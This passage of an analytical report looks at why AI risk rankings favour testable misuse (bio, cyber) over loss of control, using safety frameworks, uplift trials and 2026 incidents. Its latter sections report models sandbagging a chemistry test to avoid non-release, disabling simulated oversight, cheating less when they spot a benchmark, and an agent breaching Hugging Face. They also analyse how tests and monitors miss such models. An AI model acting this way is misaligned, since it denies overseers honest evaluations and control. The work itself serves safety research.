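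The centre still does some work that bears on loss of control. Its research blog includes a post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which is relevant because cheating can hide what a model can do. Such work can fit the mandate as an improvement in testing, even if nobody calls it research on loss of control.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre is now called CAISSI. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, still gives the same three examples in the sentence on demonstrable risks on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

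### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies' own frameworks matter to official priorities because California can penalise developers under SB 53 for breaking the frameworks they publish. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

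The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI presented the criteria, when it announced them, as a way to decide which dangers to prepare for. Each tracked area has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" level needs security controls and, in the biological and cyber categories, safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

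Several capabilities relevant to loss of control did not qualify. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine safeguards, and to sandbag, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI put these in "Research Categories", where it promises to develop better tests but sets no High or Critical threshold. An earlier version of the framework tracked "model autonomy" as a single area. In 2025 OpenAI split it up, kept tracking self-improvement, and moved the abilities to act alone for long periods and to self-replicate to the research list. It said the accounts of how these abilities would cause harm were not yet mature enough.

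OpenAI's framework is the clearest example in these documents of the suspected bias towards risks that can be tested. OpenAI explicitly required a risk to be measurable before it could be prioritised, and much of loss of control did not qualify. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A danger that OpenAI has not identified can't meet the criteria, however serious it is.

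But the criteria also removed some kinds of misuse. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It dropped persuasion from the framework because persuasion didn't fit the criteria, and now deals with it through other policies. Nuclear terrorism is an established concern among security officials, so the placement of nuclear weapons on the research list suggests that difficulty of measurement can on its own count against misuse risks as well as loss of control.

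Self-improvement shows that people can sometimes make a vague danger measurable. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that AI helps the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI worries about this partly because people could lose control of a system that improves so quickly. The threshold gives the company something to watch for, though it doesn't measure loss of control itself.

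A good test for a misuse risk such as cyberattacks can also lead a company to take more care over loss of control. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber capabilities internally on a large scale, because the model might be able to break out of the systems that contain it. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical cyber threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement covers alignment and monitoring as well as protection against criminal users.

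Incidents can change a framework too. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face. The suspicion about Astra came from assessing a tracked capability, but nobody had planned the breach as a measurement.

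### A low standard also needs a threshold

In 2025, companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. They were in effect using the highest figure they couldn't exclude, which is the rule in the last row of the table on risks A and B. Under that rule, B should come first.

A company can judge whether it has ruled out a danger only if it has defined that danger. Anthropic and OpenAI had described the level of help with weapons that would call for stronger safeguards, but there was no agreed description of the point at which an AI system becomes too likely to escape control. A company could therefore be extremely cautious about every threshold it had set and still do little about a risk for which it had set none.

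The usual complaint about demanding standards seems partly wrong. Raising the standard can push an untested risk down the list, as the arithmetic shows, but lowering it may not bring the risk back up if officials and companies respond only to named thresholds. Someone would also have to write a rough threshold for loss of control or find a substitute for one.

### The evidence against the claim

Loss of control was on the official agenda from the start, so official bodies have not taken only measurable risks seriously. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments named problems of control, alongside misuse and cybersecurity, as particular risks of the most advanced AI, and mentioned fairness and privacy among the broader effects. At the time, researchers had far better evidence of bias in real systems than of AI escaping human control.

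The International AI Safety Report moved further in that direction when its 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy to concentrate on less certain risks. The loop predicts the opposite, since weak scientific understanding counted here as a reason to study a risk. The reversal is only partial, because fraud and reliability failures are well documented and both kept their sections. Bengio and colleagues also warn that including a risk doesn't mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it.

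The people who ask for strong evidence don't rank biological weapons above loss of control either. In July 2025, twenty researchers who want policy to rest on credible evidence divided the risks in the report's first edition into two groups. They classed scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable systems, bias and privacy violations as harms already happening, and hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs as risks with partial evidence. An official who followed this division strictly would deal with scams and bias before either biological attacks or loss of control.

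Lofgren made roughly that argument in the letter against SB 1047, so in that case a demanding standard counted against prioritising the risk of biological weapons.

European rules are further evidence against a general bias towards testable risks. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control alongside misuse risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. It has headings for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*, where self-improvement is the closest category to loss of control and persuasion no longer appears. The legal requirements probably put both subjects back among the company's published commitments, whatever it thought of the available tests.

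Most of this counter-evidence concerns what official bodies list or ask companies to consider, while the evidence for a bias comes from what they test and what triggers a required response. A government can easily list loss of control as a risk because a list doesn't need a threshold. Designing a test for it with a pass mark is much harder. The EU's code falls in between, because it gives companies a reason to address loss of control but can't create scientific agreement on how much is too much.

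### Other reasons why misuse might come first

The simplest alternative explanation is that misuse was the more immediate danger. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, while criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. A government that put misuse first on that advice may have read the evidence correctly. This explanation fits 2025 better than late 2026, after an AI agent had escaped a test and entered another company's systems. It also fits cyberattacks better than biological weapons, where the danger was also uncertain.

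Security mandates explain more of the detail. Before the US institute became CAISI, it set up a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The security focus is therefore older than the phrase "demonstrable risks", so the phrase can't have caused it. A security mandate also explains why the centre's remit includes foreign backdoors despite thin evidence, and why its examples leave out fraud even though the evidence for it is good.

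Familiarity probably helps as well, because governments have long had laws, treaties and agencies that deal with weapons and hackers. An official who worries about a new route to a biological attack knows which agency to contact. No department has spent decades preparing for software that resists shutdown, so somebody would first have to create the team that asks for the tests. This would produce the same loop even without any standard of proof, since established agencies are good at getting money for problems they already handle.

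Researchers' interests also affect which tests exist. Casper and colleagues describe a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that values related to performance were much more common than user rights or ethical principles. They also note that Western debates on fairness often centre on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and language matter too. A bias test designed in California may overlook caste even though caste is no harder to measure than race. Some risks may lack tests mainly because few test builders have worried about them.

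Politics may also favour misuse over loss of control. Carvao (2025), an opinion article on CAISI's new name, argues that the change marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. A focus on misuse fits those priorities fairly well. A minister can promise to stop terrorists and foreign hackers without blaming a company at home. But if an AI system escaped control, a company would probably be at fault, perhaps one the government hopes will beat its foreign rivals.

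People can also apply a demanding standard selectively. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called action on it a solution in search of a problem. If someone can dismiss a harm as well established as bias, better tests alone won't guarantee a risk a high ranking.

These explanations overlap, and the documents don't show how much each one contributes. Still, testability is unlikely to explain most of the order. It fits OpenAI's research list well, including where nuclear weapons appear, and it fits the wording of CAISI's mandate. But it doesn't explain why biological weapons attracted so much effort when they were so hard to test, or why foreign backdoors count while domestic accidents don't.

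The incidents of 2026 allow a rough comparison between the EU and the US, because the science of testing for loss of control was equally immature in both. The EU's AI Office asked developers about containment breaches, while the American centre's published mandate still gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples of demonstrable risks. The contrast is far from conclusive, since a mandate changes more slowly than a list of questions and the centre may do more than its web page describes. But the EU's officials could ask without waiting for a better test, because they had legal powers to demand information and a code that already listed the risk.

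## How much capability evaluations prove about misuse

Officials who rank biological weapons and cyberattacks as the top AI risks can cite better tests than anyone has for loss of control, but those tests cover only some of the steps that lead to harm. For a novice to carry out a biological attack with a chatbot's help, the chatbot would have to answer questions about the relevant biology correctly. The novice would have to do the laboratory work with its help, turn the product into a working weapon, and release it before anyone intervened. Researchers have tested chatbots on biology many times and novices' laboratory work in one large trial. They have only experts' estimates for the weapon and its release.

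### What biology tests measure

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question gives 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones.

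According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions (out of 279) that don't need images. A model can therefore beat most experts and still get most of the answers wrong. A trained virologist might notice the bad advice, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

Scores at the experts' level are no longer unusual. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that its model scored about as well as the human experts on this test, and no better than other open-source models.

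Newer tests have models carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models matched or beat experts on multi-step tasks that combined biology and software. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model from 2025 also wrote and ran instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. Robots might eventually do some of the manual work that defeats beginners. But the laboratory test covered a single procedure, and a beginner would need access to such a robot.

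### Novices with AI and novices without it

In the first uplift studies, AI made little or no difference. RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with internet access only and others with a language model as well. The two sets of plans were about equally viable, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The models dated from the summer of 2023. Anthropic's 2025 trial did find that AI helped substantially, but it used models without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that the earlier studies had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants, and quickly went out of date.

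Two larger studies came out in February 2026. Both used 2025 models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so their results are already dated. But the studies are useful to compare because they used such similar models.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were probably not using them to their full ability.

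*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models with their safety filters off. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, was one of the study's funders.

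The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks. Four of 77 did so with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a beginner what healthy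 cells look like, which is hard to explain in a chat.

The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that the main obstacle was the laboratory work. Largely the same models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but had no clear effect on whether they completed the laboratory work. An official who inferred laboratory skill from the computer results would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped.

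Superforecasters and experts overestimated how much AI would help people with wet lab work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the study's results came out. The forecasters predicted that 27% of participants would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Participants in both groups did much worse, and the expected gap didn't appear.

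But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial would need 500 to 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the internet group's success rate, and Hong and colleagues had 153. Their result is good evidence against a very large effect from 2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

It is also unclear how the result applies to real attackers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers would have to find or build. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might use the models better.

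The essay also calls for studies of how much AI helps trained people, which are harder to run. In a hypothetical example, tripling a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 0.2 percentage points. Raising a trained biologist's chance by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, adds 2 percentage points, ten times as much. Novices far outnumber biologists, but a trial limited to novices could still miss a large part of the danger.

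### From laboratory work to an attack

Safety and the law rule out testing the last two steps directly, so researchers have people write plans that nobody will carry out.

Gupta and colleagues, a group from Amazon and outside consultants, published a large planning study in July 2026. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 139 worked on biological ones. Some used only ordinary internet search, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others used the model to revise a plan they had already written. Experts in the science and in terrorism then rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

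The model gave no "material" help with biological attacks. Of the four kinds of attack, only radiological attacks met the study's criteria. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

The definition of "material" was demanding, requiring an improvement that was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale for both new and revised plans. A model that was excellent at fixing other people's plans but couldn't help start one would not have qualified. Amazon was also assessing its own model, though it used outside experts and criteria set in advance.

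The experts estimated that an AI-assisted biological plan would have a 7% chance of leading to the release of a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. These figures use the lower of the scientific and terrorism experts' averages. They are forecasts about plans that nobody tried, so they don't measure the missing steps. The forecasts for the laboratory trial were far too high, which is a reason for caution about these.

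Small effects could still compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. But people who fail one step tend to fail others, so the steps aren't independent. And if the chance of success at a sixth step stayed at one in a thousand, the whole attack could not be more likely to succeed than that.

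### When developers cannot rule out the danger

Developers have sometimes acted before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability. It called this a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the models had reached that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed its threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

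This put the burden of proof on the developers. The laboratory trial shows how much a decision about safeguards can depend on who bears that burden. Suppose a company will add safeguards if AI doubles a novice's chance of success. Two officials could both read the trial correctly and disagree about whether safeguards are necessary. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, so an official who wants proof of danger will conclude that they are unnecessary. But the interval also extends to 2.62, which is more than double, so an official who wants the danger ruled out will conclude that they are needed.

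The choice also affects how much developers gain from good tests. If others must prove the danger, a developer with poor tests is unlikely to have to add safeguards, since poor tests rarely prove anything. If the developer must rule the danger out, a poor test leaves it paying for safeguards that a bigger or better trial might show to be unnecessary. This is a good reason to prefer the 2025 standard, at least for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a filter on questions about weapons.

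Since nobody can rule out a danger completely, someone has to decide how small a remaining risk is acceptable, and so far developers have mostly decided this themselves. A low standard of proof doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. GovAI's essay recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because the companies need the practice.

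Loss of control has not had the same treatment, partly because there is no agreed threshold. In 2025, developers could also argue that their models weren't capable enough to pose the danger, because AI agents still failed at long tasks. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it is much less convincing after the breach of Hugging Face.

Biological misuse and loss of control also differ in whether a company has to test for motive. Some people want to commit mass murder, so a company assessing biological risk can assume a malicious user and test only how much the model would help them. For loss of control, the company also has to find out whether the model itself would act against its developer, and a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

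Safeguards against loss of control are also harder to target than safeguards against biological misuse. A filter can block questions about pathogens and leave the rest of the model useful. But the abilities that might let a system escape control, such as planning, writing software and working alone for long periods, are the ones customers pay for, so removing them would make the model much less valuable.

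These differences are good reasons to use different safeguards, but weaker reasons to use a different standard of proof. If a company adds filters because it can't rule out a biological catastrophe, then by the same reasoning it could monitor its agents closely and limit their access to outside computers because it can't rule out a loss of control. OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for models with High cyber capability are a step in this direction.

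### Checking cyber tests against events

Cyberattacks are common, so researchers should be able to compare test results with what attackers actually do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The 157 participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish, and half the participants were given AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Most differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks.

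In the trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, possibly by giving them enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed at least three more attempts. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, including o3 and GPT-5, so it can't show what newer models would do.

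In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were partly misled by scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, and by tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

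The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But the organisations using Mythos Preview had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. If they searched 3.6 times as hard as before, an older model might have produced the same increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

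The jump is clearer in simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In one difficult simulation, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. By September, OpenAI's Astra could exploit flaws in many such systems. Results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what the most capable models can do at the end of 2026.

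The record of real attacks is much less precise than the tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a security company's finding that attacks on people's online identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. They are less sure about theft of data and passwords, where AI appeared to play a limited part. Better detection may also explain part of any increase. If defenders noticed 66% of attacks instead of 50%, the recorded number would rise by 32% even if the actual number stayed the same.

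AI's role in an attack is clearest when the developer can see what the attacker asked its model to do. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. When an attacker downloads an open-weight model, the developer has no record of those requests. Documented cases may therefore overrepresent attackers who use the big companies' models.

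### The dispute over the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. It is one of the year's best-documented large cyberattacks, but people still disagree about AI's role in it.

Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, describes Binance's findings. In June an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's team. In September another engineer ran malicious code that was supposedly an exercise for a job interview. The hackers used that engineer's computer to reach two more in October, then got into the systems that control the exchange's funds. US agencies blamed North Korea, which denied it.

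The arguments about AI began before these findings came out. On 30 October, Sinkewicz reported a warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking (*Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, 2026). Three days later, Constantin reported that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and deceive people (*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, 2026). That is plausible, but a group's general use of AI doesn't show that it used AI in this theft. Roberts expected AI to "turbocharge" such attacks soon (*Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, 2026).

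After Binance published its findings, attention moved to the company's own use of AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed employees who used AI to write software. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, pointed instead to the hackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools on 20 October to help them reach the two additional computers (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Segal considered this the only new part of the attack. The fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords were familiar methods, and none of them "required a model".

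Segal's reading fits the published findings best. But it doesn't establish how much the AI tool mattered, because the hackers might have found another way to reach those computers. Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026, so its attackers were persistent. The findings also don't rule out that the hackers used AI privately, for example to write convincing messages to the engineers.

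An official who counts every theft in which AI played some part would add $6.3 billion to the estimated harm from AI, while one who counts only losses that would not have happened without AI might add nothing. Neither figure would help much in judging the tests, because benchmarks of exploit writing don't measure whether an engineer will believe a fake recruiter.

### What a strong test result can justify

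A strong evaluation result is a good reason to test the next step. When models began to beat virologists at troubleshooting, a laboratory trial became much more valuable than another set of questions. A strong result can also justify cheap safeguards, especially ones that also help against attackers who don't use AI.

A high score on a capability test is a weak reason to rank a risk above one that nobody has tested. Suppose officials think there is a 50–100% chance that a model knows enough to help with an attack, and a 0.01–1% chance that, if it does, everything else the attack requires will also happen. The overall chance is between 0.005% and 1%. A perfect test score raises the first figure to 100%, but the overall chance is still between 0.01% and 1%. Almost all of the uncertainty remains because it comes from the second figure, which the test doesn't measure.

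A weak result doesn't justify moving a risk far down the list either, particularly if the trial was small or the models are old. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GovAI's essay suggests running such trials every six months, because careful studies take too long to fit into companies' release schedules. Until that happens, officials will often have to choose between a recent benchmark, which measures only the first step, and a laboratory trial of models that people have stopped using.

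The case for ranking cyberattacks high is stronger than the case for biological weapons. Researchers have measured the capability, attackers demonstrably use AI, and the attacks cause real losses, though nobody knows how much AI adds to them. The evidence that AI helps with biological weapons is strong for knowledge, mixed for laboratory work and speculative for the steps after that. Biological weapons rank high mainly because of how many people an attack could kill and because there is a plausible account of how AI might help. Officials can reasonably rank a risk on those grounds, but then they can't dismiss loss of control merely because parts of the argument for it are also untested.

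## Can loss of control be shown before it happens?

Researchers can't demonstrate a full loss of control without causing one, so they look for the conditions that would make it possible. Bengio and colleagues name three in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An AI system would need the capability to undermine people's control over it and a tendency to use that capability. Someone would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity, for example with access to outside computers and little monitoring.

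These conditions call for different kinds of evidence. Testers can measure capability by telling a model to escape from a sealed-off computer and seeing whether it succeeds. Success doesn't show that the model would try this unasked, so to learn about propensity, testers have to watch what it does when nobody has told it to misbehave. Deployment is the easiest condition to check because a company can look up what its agents have permission to do, although outsiders usually can't.

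A loss of control requires all three conditions at once, so strong evidence that one is missing would be reassuring even if we knew little about the other two. Bengio and colleagues made this kind of judgment in February 2026, when they saw early signs of the relevant skills but concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities a loss of control would require. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. A system that can't work for an hour without a serious mistake is unlikely to keep evading people who are trying to shut it down.

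By spring the gap had narrowed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment, covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), these agents could complete some tasks that take a person more than two days. (METR normally counts tasks that a model completes about half the time, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the half-hour figure.) METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents operate outside the company's control, but not to make it robust. Means, motive and opportunity are close to the three conditions, so METR thought all three were plausibly present in a weak form.

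### What laboratory tests have found

Much of the evidence on propensity comes from experiments, such as those in which models disabled simulated oversight. Quartz describes another experiment, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers asked a model to do well on a chemistry test, but its instructions also revealed that high performers would not be released. The model reasoned through its options and deliberately answered six of ten questions wrong.

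The chemistry result matters for capability as well as propensity, because if a model will fail on purpose, a low score no longer shows that it lacks a skill.

Critics object that such contrived settings prove little. The researchers gave the model a reason to fail and put it where the model would read it, which few real customers would do. Models also learn from a lot of fiction about scheming machines, so a model might be continuing the story the scenario suggests. If researchers try 200 scenarios and publish only the two with alarming results, readers will learn that a behaviour occurs but not how rare it is.

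These are good reasons not to infer from the experiments how often the behaviour occurs, but they are weaker reasons to ignore it, since an agent that is imitating a story can still damage a computer system. Rare conditions also come up often when a company runs enough tasks. If one task in 100,000 created conditions similar to those in the experiments, a company that ran ten million tasks a day would create them 100 times a day.

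### Why a clean result may prove little

When a test finds nothing alarming, the value of that result depends on how often the test would have caught a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would undermine control if it had the opportunity, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models passes 10 of them, along with all 900 harmless ones, so about 1% of the 910 models that pass are dangerous. A test that catches only 20% passes 80 dangerous models, so about 8% of the 980 that pass are dangerous, which is only slightly below the initial 10%.

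This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If p is the chance of danger before the test and s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is

p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)]

A clean result looks the same from either of the two tests, so an official who reads the test report can't tell which one was used. If the official thinks both are equally likely, they should use the average catch rate of 55%, which leaves a chance of about 5%.

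The difference can change a decision. In the earlier example, a government with a 50% chance of getting evidence in time should act when the risk is above about 2%. A clean result from the better test would lower a 10% risk below that threshold, but one from the weaker test would leave it far above. Two officials could therefore agree on the initial risk, the consequences of acting or waiting, and the test results, but still disagree about what to do because they trust the test differently.

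Testers can try to make up for weak tests by running more of them. Eleven tests that each catch 20% of dangerous models would together catch about 91%, if each test's misses were independent of the others'. But if dangerous models pass because they recognise tests, the same models may pass all eleven. The chance that a passing model is dangerous would then stay near 8% however many tests the developer ran.

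Nobody knows the catch rate for loss of control, meaning the share of dangerous models that testing would detect, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous. Researchers can deliberately train flaws into models and count how many the testers find, but these flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. METR's pilot has a similar limitation. URIBurner's summary gives a catch rate of more than 80% for agent monitoring systems, but that figure comes from artificial scenarios.

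### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues reported in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Developers seem to produce this ability partly by accident. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, they reasoned more about the scenario they were in. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from near zero to almost the level of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted while working through one scenario that the scenario was likely fictional.

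Some of the most detailed figures concern Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that show some of what happens inside a model, and a second model then judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

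That is a serious gap, because estimating the catch rate requires knowing the effect on behaviour. As a pessimistic example, if awareness hid dangerous behaviour in all of that 43%, and the audit would otherwise have caught it, a single test would catch 57% of dangerous models. A clean result would then reduce a 10% risk to about 5%. The real catch rate could be much higher, since auditors run many scenarios and a model would have to recognise the ones that mattered. It could also be lower if the tools missed some of the awareness.

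*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task environment.

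*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might continue despite a warning that it would otherwise have obeyed.

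The two findings may be compatible. The line in the Fable experiment stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. The findings also came from different models and tasks. Together they suggest that a test result can be wrong in either direction, depending on what the model thinks the test is about.

The assumption of no false alarms fails if tests can also make harmless models look bad. Suppose the group of 1,000 contains 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would flag 90 of each. Only half of the flagged models would be dangerous, so a company that dismissed an alarming result as a misunderstanding would be right half the time.

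OpenAI said in December that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder. One response is to rely less on tests. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses automated auditors to look for misbehaviour.

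Companies increasingly depend on monitoring, but it is becoming less reliable. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening.

### What agents did in 2026

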